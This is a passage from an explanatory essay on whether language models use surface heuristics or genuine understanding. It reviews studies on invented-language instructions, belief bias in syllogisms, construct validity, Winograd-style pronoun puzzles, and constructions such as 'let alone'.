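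Lupyan's positive argument is weaker. He asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could all be mistaking parroting for competent use of language. Their experience shows that the models are useful and fluent, but a model that combined understanding with good shortcuts would impress them too. To separate understanding from shortcuts, researchers need tasks on which familiar patterns lead to the wrong output.

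### Following the rules of invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed tasks of this kind in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. "Stochastic parrot" is a 2021 label for a program that strings words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The researchers tested a strong version of the idea, that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to models in plain English and gave no examples of the desired output. GPT-4o, Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, OLMo 2 and a base version of Llama 3 each produced 50 outputs per task. These models are all well behind current ones, so their failures are mostly of historical interest.

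In the first task, the models wrote short stories in response to three prompts. One asked for a story in English. Another listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", but still asked for an English story. The last presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echo what is in the prompt, the two prompts with the list should have similar effects. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed extra material such as written reasoning.

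| Model | English story, no list | English story, list shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Llama 3 reached only 0.04% in the new language, not reliably more than when it had only seen the list. The other models clearly did more than echo the prompt. But in ordinary text, English usually follows a request for English, so a fairly shallow association could produce much of this difference.

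In the second task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. This goes against a strong tendency in English for verbs that appear together to be related. With this version, every model produced verb pairs that were less similar in meaning. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, which suggests that the extra demand made the task harder.

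The third task was to translate between two invented systems, applying about 15 rules at once. In one system, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies the endings therefore gets every tense wrong. A harder version used mainly digits and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt.

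On the version with letters, all the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but random strings are easy to beat, since copying pieces of the prompt would help. Copying gives no advantage on the harder version, where Qwen3 with reasoning on had a median similarity to the key of 0.65, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0.

The study's best evidence is that Qwen3 sometimes matched an answer key exactly. A model relying on common word sequences would be very unlikely to produce such an answer. Recall is also unlikely, because the researchers searched eight training datasets for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that at least some outputs depend on an abstract grasp of what the instructions mean. A few successes are enough to refute the claim that models never do this,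 but they don't show how often models do it when a familiar pattern is available and usually works.

Zimmerman and colleagues nevertheless distrust standard benchmarks. OLMo 2 scored 85.6% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, yet it failed at the hardest translation. Their tasks may measure something else, but the researchers think it more likely that many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are said to measure, because a model can succeed without it.

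This contrast is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true of some benchmarks. Someone who reliably follows ordinary instructions could fail to apply 17 unfamiliar rules at once, and models have the added problem that strange strings break into many more tokens. The researchers note that their tests can't distinguish failing to understand a rule from understanding it but being unable to apply it.

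### Proofs that nobody had written before

New mathematical results are another way to rule out recall. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in the formal language Lean, so a computer can check every step. On November 21, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

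Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because none existed. It could have recalled known theorems and techniques, but these still had to be combined into a new argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The steps of a proof also depend on context, since changing a definition or an assumption can invalidate later steps that rely on it. It is hard to see how a model could contribute so much to a long proof if its output were insensitive to such changes.

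A correct proof doesn't imply that the model is usually right. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model proposes a good next step half the time. Without feedback, its chance of getting them all right is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹. If a checker rejected each bad step and let the model try again, the model would finish after about 2,000 attempts on average. Real proof search is much harder, because a valid step can lead nowhere, but the example shows how a model that is often wrong can still produce a correct proof when its steps are checked.

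Ordinary language rarely provides such a check. A model that misunderstands who "he" refers to in a story gets no error message, and its answer may read as well as the right one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how well models interpret an ambiguous request or judge what a speaker meant.

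The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a model helped produce, refutes the idea that models can only repeat what they have read, but it doesn't settle whether a model used the meaning of a particular test item or a cue in its wording. We could safely infer that a person who helped with such a proof would understand a sentence about a doctor and an actor, but that inference is less safe for a model, as Fodor's point about chess suggests.

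## The case that models do both and that a total score cannot say how much

A third view is that a language model uses surface cues on some items and the meaning of the text on others, or uses both for the same answer. Few people on either side would flatly deny this. Futrell and Mahowald, for example, claim only that models don't rely "purely" on heuristics. The dispute is then about how much models rely on each, which can differ from task to task.

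In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can reach a right answer by recalling a text, by following learned associations or by searching through intermediate steps. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next from learned associations, but both get the same score for a right answer.

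Simple algebra shows why the total can't reveal the proportions. Suppose a cue points to the wrong answer on a share q of the items:

total score = (1 − q) × (accuracy where cue and meaning agree) + q × (accuracy where they conflict)

A total score can't show how accurate a model is on items where the cue agrees with the right answer and how accurate it is on items where the cue conflicts with it. If a test has equal numbers of each (q = 0.5), a model that gets all the agreeing items and 70% of the conflicting ones right scores 85%. A model that gets 85% of each kind right has the same score, although its errors have nothing to do with the cue.

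### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have studied one such cue, the believability of a conclusion, in people for decades. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so believability doesn't affect validity. People often accept the argument "every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays." They are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors", although both versions are invalid. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

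In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in models. They wrote new problems, to reduce the risk that models had already seen them, and gave them to five models and 985 people. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The second was to judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The syllogisms came in twelve sets of four. The four arguments in each set used the same three nouns and covered every combination of valid or invalid with believable or unbelievable.

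In the third task, the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Lampinen and colleagues compared arbitrary rules like this with realistic ones, such as the rule that passengers leaving the US must have shown a passport.

On the puddle sentences, people and models were nearly always right, and believability had no significant effect on accuracy. It had a large effect on the syllogisms. The statistical tables in a longer version, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), imply these accuracies for three of the models:

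| Model | Believability supports the right answer | Believability conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

PaLM 2-M's answers mostly depended on whether the conclusion was believable, although its average of 56% looks like guessing on a test with two options. Believability affected people's answers in the same direction, and models tended to succeed on the syllogisms that people got right.

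People did no better than chance on the card task overall. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models generally did better than people. They also did better with realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these results describe older systems. They do show that the balance between heuristics and understanding can vary within one model, depending on how the task is posed. Believability affected Chinchilla less when it had to pick the valid conclusion from a list of candidates than when it had to judge a single argument.

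### Logic and belief in newer models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, repeated the syllogism test on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also well behind today's best. They built 1,280 arguments from sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and defined a content effect, CE, where A is accuracy:

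CE = ½ × [(A for valid, plausible − A for valid, implausible) + (A for invalid, implausible − A for invalid, plausible)]

A CE of 1 means judgements of validity follow plausibility completely, and a CE of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average. The table gives results for two of the models, with and without written reasoning.

| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
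|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Total | 81.6% | 94.6% | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| CE | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Qwen3-14B's direct total of 86.5% shows little beyond how the model performs on this mix of items. If its accuracy on each kind of item stayed the same, the total would be 78% when plausibility conflicted with logic on nine items in ten, and 95% when it conflicted on one in ten. A user could not learn from either total that the model rejects 39% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

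Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for arguments that a model called invalid from the average for those it called valid, which gave a "direction" for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using statements that the model called true or false. In the two models above, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could flip its judgement of validity. Models whose two directions were more similar tended to show larger content effects.

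This is better evidence for a mixture than accuracy alone, because the researchers changed one factor and observed the result. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who reached a compatible conclusion by tracing circuits inside models. They found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with world knowledge.

A 2026 contest on syllogisms builds the content effect into its scoring. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

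score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

This penalises a model directly for following plausibility, while plain accuracy does so only indirectly. But a middling score could come from either frequent errors of any kind or a strong bias, so readers need both numbers.

### A bias that people share

People who accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable still understand sentences about students and essays, so the same mistake can't by itself show that a model doesn't understand them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be "a graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models. The bias may even be useful. Most situations people meet and most text models predict are believable, so relying on belief will usually help.

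Others can answer that the same mistake may have different causes in people and models. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that models copied faulty inferences from human writing. On the card task, models were less likely than people to choose the two cards named in the rule, and more likely to choose a card like F, which can't break it. This difference is suggestive at best, because the models' errors depended partly on the scoring method. We also have plenty of evidence from outside the test that people understand what they read, whereas a benchmark score is often offered as the evidence that a model does.

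Both sides are partly right. If a person or a model changes an answer only because the conclusion has become less believable, the answer fails an invariance test, which is evidence against the use of logic on that item. It is much weaker evidence against understanding of the sentences, because judging whether a conclusion is believable usually takes some grasp of what it means. The comparison with people also doesn't excuse every heuristic, since word overlap on HANS misled BERT but apparently not the crowd workers.

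### What a claim about ability requires

Three kinds of evidence bear on a test's construct validity, that is, on whether it measures the ability it is said to measure:

- Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity).
- They should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).
- Their results should predict behaviour outside the test.

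If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlated no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, the scores would not be evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis posted in February 2026, tries to estimate abilities from such patterns. It uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, counting and sarcasm. The starting point is a latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology:

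score of model j on task i = Σ (over abilities k) Lᵢₖ × Fₖⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Fₖⱼ is how much of ability k the model has, Lᵢₖ is how much the task depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is error. The abilities can't be observed directly, so the method infers them from how scores rise and fall together.

In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Other researchers had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns thinks it mostly reflects model size. The proposed alternative makes each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. Its three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, loosely correspond to counting and simple parsing, to judgements about meaning such as spotting sarcasm, and to keeping track of changes over several steps.

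The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, although the thesis credits the size term with showing that the single factor was an illusion. A version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). All three new factors also still rise with model size.

Kearns then tested prediction by withholding one task at a time. The new method had a smaller error than its main rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64).

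Even a clear factor wouldn't show how much models rely on heuristics. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, and the score depended on which option letter a model gave the highest probability. If some models had learned a trick for such questions, their scores across tasks would rise together, just as they would if those models understood more. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need tests that require the same understanding but on which the trick doesn't work.

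### When tests of one ability disagree

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines tests of whether a system can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and a later "he". Porada argues that broad conclusions do not hold when researchers disagree about what they are measuring, or when tests meant to measure the same ability rank models differently.

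Suppose model A beats model B on one pronoun test and loses on another. Each result may be accurate, but neither supports the claim that A is better at resolving pronouns. The tests may require different skills, or one may reward a cue that only one model uses. Across seven datasets, Porada found that the results often reflected differences in how each dataset defined and annotated coreference. Porada and Jackie Cheung also found conflicting results in their pronoun experiments.

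Even when one system consistently outscores another, people can misidentify the reason. When Porada gave five coreference systems comparable underlying language models, most of the progress reported over five years disappeared. Much of the newer systems' advantage had come from better language models, and less from their designs.

He says it would be presumptuous to declare any evaluation simply valid or invalid. Some evaluations pass his check. Balepur and Rudinger's paired questions, for example, ranked models almost exactly as the original benchmarks did.

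### Whether any result could count against this view

The view that models use both heuristics and understanding fits any result if its supporters attribute every success to understanding and every failure to heuristics. The essay in Quanta Magazine similarly criticizes "jagged intelligence", an industry term for uneven ability, and translates it as "when it works, it works".

Defenders can reply that the pure alternatives make more precise predictions, and that these predictions are wrong. A model that judged validity only by plausibility would get every conflicting syllogism wrong, for a CE of 1, while one that applied the rules of logic without error would get them all right, for a CE of 0. The direct answers of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B fall between these extremes. A model that used plausibility on a random share w of the items and logic on the rest would have an accuracy of 1 − w on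 conflicting items and a CE of w.

This simple mixture can be tested, which is a point in the view's favour. It predicts that plausibility affects valid and invalid arguments equally. For Qwen2.5-32B the effects are fairly close, at 39 points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones, but for Qwen3-14B they are 36 and 6. Qwen3-14B often rejects a valid argument when its conclusion is implausible, but seldom accepts an invalid one because its conclusion is plausible. Any account of how it combines logic and belief has to explain this difference.

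An intermediate average is still weak evidence of a graded process, because a model could produce one by following logic on every argument of one type and plausibility on every argument of another. To rule this out, researchers can change the strength of a cue in small steps, for example by varying the distance in a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. They can also look at a model's probabilities. On the puddle sentences, where accuracy barely varied, the models in Lampinen and colleagues' study were less confident when the right answer contradicted common knowledge, so belief was influencing them even when it didn't change their answers.

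The view is most useful when it predicts where heuristics will matter. Lampinen and colleagues expected belief to have little effect on the easy inferences and more on the syllogisms, and it did. Nwadike and colleagues recommend examining a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer, which might show directly when it takes a shortcut. But Kambhampati's laboratory found that replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't worsen a model's performance on a formal reasoning task, so the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produce its answer.

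## Reworded puzzles and rare sentence patterns

Since a model's written steps can be misleading, researchers also look for evidence in its answers. Some run invariance tests, in which they reword questions that models usually answer well. Others use sentence patterns so rare that a model has had few examples to imitate. Both approaches test whether success depends on familiar wording. Much of the work on rewording uses Winograd schemas, which once seemed impossible for any program to solve without common sense.

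### A puzzle meant to defeat word association

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, "it" refers to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these puzzles in 2011 as a test of whether programs understand language. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a similar pair.

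A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. Any other rule that ignores the word that changes will also score 50%. A program could still do better by associating that word with one of the nouns, so Levesque's conditions excluded pairs that make this possible. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that zoomed by a school bus "because it was going so fast". This sentence breaks the conditions because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

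The conditions were hard to meet. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, wrote about three an hour, and the standard test has only 273 sentences. Other researchers later found that simple word associations solve 37 of them. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People talk about repairing roofs much more than about repairing trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to suggest that "it" is the roof.

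Programs did poorly on these puzzles for several years and then improved quickly. In a 2016 contest on 60 similar pronoun problems, the best of six programs scored 58%. In May 2019, a system that Kocijan helped build scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both systems used language models trained on large amounts of text and then on pronoun problems.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" instead of work on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, now agree with him. They reason, much as Fodor did about chess, that people may need common sense to resolve these pronouns but a program may not. This reasoning doesn't show that the models used tricks. The evidence Kocijan and colleagues give that language models lack common sense consists largely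 of mistakes that models from 2022 or earlier made on other tasks.

### How WinoGrande filtered its questions

With *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a larger version of the test without its accidental cues. Paid crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs called twins. A blank replaces the pronoun, and the model chooses which of two nouns or names belongs there. Other workers checked each question and rejected those they could answer from the few words around the blank. About 53,000 questions remained.

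People can miss patterns that a model would find, so the researchers added an automatic filter called AFLITE. It works as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the questions, then discard them.
2. Use this model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right answer from the embeddings. Each learns from a different random sample of 10,000 questions and makes predictions for the rest.
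4. Give each question a score, the share of predictions about it that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75. Repeat from step 3 until a round removes fewer than 500, or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

After the removals, 12,282 questions remained. The removed questions included a pair about a monkey that plays with balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" either exciting or dull. A solver only has to match the positive word to the balls, which the monkey likes, and the negative word to the blocks. Counting individual words would not reveal this pattern, because it depends on how two parts of the sentence relate.

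People scored 94% on the filtered questions. The best model scored 79.1% after training on all the examples, including those the filter had removed, and 59.4% after training on the smallest set. The gap is hard to interpret because the filter removes questions whose answers are easy to extract from RoBERTa's embeddings, whether the model relied on a cue or on understanding. The best model was a version of RoBERTa, so the filter had selected questions that were hard for that model in particular.

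The filter was also applied to questions one at a time, so it sometimes removed only one of a pair. About a third of the remaining questions have no twin, so they can't be scored by the stricter method that twins allow.

### Giving credit only for both twins

Suppose a model solves both questions in 80% of pairs and gives the same answer to both twins in the other 20%. Since twins have different right answers, it gets exactly one question right in each of those pairs. In general:

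accuracy on single questions = (share of pairs with both right) + ½ × (share of pairs with one right)

The model therefore scores 80% + 10% = 90% on single questions, but only 80% on pairs. Random guessing gives 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs. A model that always ignored the word that changes would also get 50% on single questions, but 0% on pairs.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, recommend this kind of scoring, which Gardner and colleagues also used, for any test with closely matched items. Where answers get graded scores instead of right or wrong, a group of items gets the score of its worst member:

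group score = min (score on item 1, score on item 2, …)

They trained a large version of RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on complete pairs from both tests. They then checked for cues by removing parts of the sentences. In one version they deleted the two nouns, leaving strings such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". A person could not work out the answer from either version.

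| What the model saw | Original schemas, single | Original schemas, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |

The full-sentence scores on the original schemas almost exactly match the worked example. They imply that the model gave both twins the same answer in every pair it failed, so in about a fifth of the pairs it did not respond to the word that changes the correct answer. It also solved 40.4% of these pairs with the nouns deleted, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the original schemas must contain usable cues. WinoGrande seems to contain fewer. Memorization may also have helped, since the model solved the famous trophy pair in both damaged versions.

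Elazar and colleagues suspected that training on tens of thousands of WinoGrande questions had taught models some of the facts they needed. One training question implies that steel is harder than wood, which would help with a schema about a steel ball crashing through a table. So they tested six models without this training. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the word that differs between the twins, and checked which of the two words the model assigned a higher probability. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 58.7% on single WinoGrande questions and 20.8% on pairs. Because guessing would be expected to score 25% on pairs, they concluded that even this model performed randomly.

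That conclusion is too strong. The two scores imply that the model chose the same word for both twins in about 76% of the pairs and got both wrong in only about 3%. So it usually didn't respond to the change of noun, but when it did choose different words, it matched them correctly about six times out of seven. If it had been guessing, it would have got both wrong as often as both right.

### WinoWhat: the same puzzles in different words

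Twin scoring changes only one word of the original question. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) instead reworded WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions so that the blank came at the end. For instance, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the _ is too large" might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because of the large size of the _". Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, generated new versions. The researchers chose the best one for each question, corrected 433 of these by hand, and dropped 82 questions that they considered flawed in the original.

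They tested ten open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. All ten did worse on the reworded questions:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% |
| OPT 6.7B | 66% | 54% |
| OPT 13B | 65% | 56% |
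| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

Guessing gives 50%, so Llama 2 70B fell from 28 points above chance to 20, and several smaller models lost most of their advantage over guessing. Gevers and colleagues think this suggests that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason.

But the researchers changed the scoring along with the wording. For an original question, they put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that followed, such as "is too large". Nothing follows the blank in a reworded question, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. A model might now choose "suitcase" over "trophy" partly because it is the more common word. The original method avoids this problem because it compares the same words after each option. The researchers think that the new scoring better measures whether a model has identified the right noun, and that this may explain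 the drop. If so, the drop shows that the usual score is too generous, but not necessarily that the models depend on familiar wording.

The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation in two older model families with public training data, Llama 1 and Pythia. Pythia's data contained none of the WinoGrande development questions, and Llama 1's contained 22 of them (1.7%). Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22, but 22 questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also searched only for complete copies, so they would have missed reworded duplicates like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

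The Pythia results are harder to explain by memorization, because the models had not seen the original questions. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% on the original wording but stayed between 52% and 53% on the reworded questions. The larger models had become better at something that helps with the original questions but not the reworded ones.

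Gevers and colleagues then reworded 100 of the original Winograd schemas, many of which are widely available online, and 100 WinoGrande test questions with unpublished answers. On average, the ten models lost 24 points on the schemas and 9 points on the WinoGrande questions, the same as on the development set. The new scoring applied to both samples, so it can't easily explain the extra 15 points lost on the schemas. More likely, the models were familiar with the published schemas, and memory probably inflated their scores on the original wording. Most of the drop on WinoGrande has some other cause.

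These results don't cover current frontier models. The newest family in the main comparison, Gemma 2, dates from 2024, and WinoWhat's scoring requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

### Pronouns in ordinary text

The creators of the Winograd schemas expected them to be harder than ordinary pronouns. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested an assumption that follows from this. If system A beats system B on the hard set, it should also beat B on ordinary examples of the same task:

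U(A, hard set) > U(B, hard set) ⇒ U(A, ordinary set) > U(B, ordinary set)

U is a system's accuracy on a dataset. The researchers used five collections of Winograd-style puzzles and six collections of pronouns from existing text, including news, conversations, Wikipedia and English exams. They converted every item to the same form, with one pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to.

The assumption held in a comparison of language models with an older program that follows hand-written rules. Llama 3.1 8B generally did better than this program on both the puzzles and the ordinary text. The assumption failed in a comparison of Llama 3.1 70B, with 32 worked examples in its prompt, and Maverick, a 2024 system trained specifically to find expressions that refer to the same thing.

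| System | Winograd schemas | OntoGUM (varied genres) | PreCo (English exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Maverick | 71% | 90% | 94% |

Llama 3.1 70B made far fewer errors than Maverick on the puzzles, but 60% more on OntoGUM and twice as many on PreCo. The pattern was similar on the other collections, except for a set of puzzles that other researchers had made by altering real forum posts. Training a smaller Llama model on Winograd-style puzzles made the contrast with Maverick greater.

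Maverick had an advantage on OntoGUM, which follows the same guidelines as Maverick's training data, OntoNotes. OntoNotes is a large collection of text in which experts marked which expressions refer to the same thing. But Maverick also did better on collections with different guidelines, so training on the OntoNotes guidelines can't fully explain its better results.

The researchers checked whether the language model was overlooking simple grammatical information. Telling it the gender of each noun raised its accuracy on one collection from 86% to 87%, and telling it whether each noun was singular or plural didn't help. They suggest another possibility, that learning to predict text teaches models something close to judging which noun would sound most natural in place of a pronoun. That noun is usually the right answer in a Winograd schema, but not always in ordinary text.

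This hypothesis is still untested, but the two systems had different strengths. Maverick was relatively good at pronouns for people or things that a passage mentions often, and Llama at pronouns for those it mentions rarely. When Porada and Cheung sent each pronoun to the system likely to handle it better, the combination scored 84% on the schemas, 90% on OntoGUM and 95% on PreCo.

The accuracy of 84% to 88% on ordinary pronouns shows that success on the puzzles is weaker evidence of skill with pronouns in general than the puzzles' designers had hoped. It hardly suggests that a model can't use context. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the researchers expect larger models to do better.

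### "Let alone"

A reader of "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" learns that the red crate is heavier, although no word in the sentence says so. The information comes from the pattern "not X, let alone Y", which implies that Y is the more extreme case. Linguists who work in construction grammar treat patterns like this as units that pair a form with a meaning. The form has some odd restrictions:

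- It normally needs a negative, so "I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" is wrong.
- It can't join two complete clauses, as in "I can't sing let alone I can't dance".
- It can't appear in a sentence such as "It's tea let alone coffee that I can't afford".

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 97 million parameters on about 100 million words, comparable to what a person hears while growing up. "Let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times in this text. They then made thousands of test sentences from templates and compared the sentences' scores, corrected for how common the individual words are.

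The test of form measured how much a change, such as removing "not", lowered the score of a sentence with "let alone". The model was correct if the same change lowered the score of a matching sentence with "and" by the same amount or less. It had to pass with the colours in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 98.6% for the missing negative, 88.1% for the complete clauses and 96.5% for the last restriction. When the change was acceptable with both "let alone" and "and", its accuracy was 31% to 38%, fairly close to the 25% expected if it had no preference.

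The test of meaning added a second sentence saying either that the red crate was heavier or that the blue one was. The models scored 4.9%, far below 25%. A model whose preference depended on the colour words, regardless of their order, would get one order right and the other wrong, and so fail nearly every item. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the models had learned the opposite meaning. The differences between the scores were also close to zero. Most likely, "let alone" had almost no influence on which crate the models expected to be heavier.

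The models had learned the form without relying much on examples of the phrase itself. When the researchers removed every sentence with "let alone", "much less", "never mind" or "not to mention" from the training text and trained new models, accuracy on the three restrictions stayed between 92% and 98%. When they instead removed every sentence with the word "let" or the word "alone", accuracy on the restrictions about clauses and about sentences like the one with tea and coffee fell to between 0% and 8%.

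But models that had never seen either word still scored 62.9% on the missing-negative test. They can't have known anything about "let alone", so something else must explain part of the success on it. The researchers suspect that the sentences with "and" are responsible, since English speakers often use "or" after a negative.

When Scivetti and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same "let alone" items as multiple-choice questions, it chose the right follow-up 94% of the time. The change of method makes the difference between 4.9% and 94% hard to interpret, but the failure clearly does not extend to a model of that size. The study is evidence about how much a model can learn from a limited amount of text, and it gives no reason to think that today's models misinterpret the phrase.

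### Nine constructions, and invented words

"Let alone" could be an unusual case. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests nine constructions with 43,000 pairs of short texts. In one pair, both texts begin with "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and then state who provided the receipt. They differ only in the name at the end, and the model should give a higher probability to the text with "Gianna". Other items concern whether someone who "kicked at the ball" definitely kicked it. The majority answer among three people was right on 96.65% of a sample of 896 items.

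Models trained on 10 million to 100 million words scored close to chance (50%). RoBERTa-large averaged 67%. Llama 3.1 70B did well on some constructions but failed others completely. Training it to follow instructions improved some results but worsened those for "let alone". GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions accurately.

GPT-5's result comes with two qualifications. The researchers had no access to its probabilities, so they questioned it directly. They had also used a version of GPT-5 to fill in the templates for the test sentences, so the phrasing may have suited it. Even so, the result fits with GPT-4.1's success on "let alone". Newer models have since replaced both, and there is little reason to expect them to do worse.

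Oba and Sugawara tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 at different points in their training. After about 50 billion tokens, the models got roughly 80% of the items in a standard grammar test right, and they improved little after that. But their scores on the meanings of constructions kept rising until the end of training.

To detect shallow heuristics, the researchers also checked whether a model kept choosing "Gianna" after they swapped the two names, and whether it chose her as both the person who provided the receipt and the person who received it. These biases were weak at first, grew during training, and then declined. The models seem to have gone from guessing, to relying on cues such as a name's position, to more accurate judgements. The same test could therefore support opposite conclusions about a model at different points in its training.

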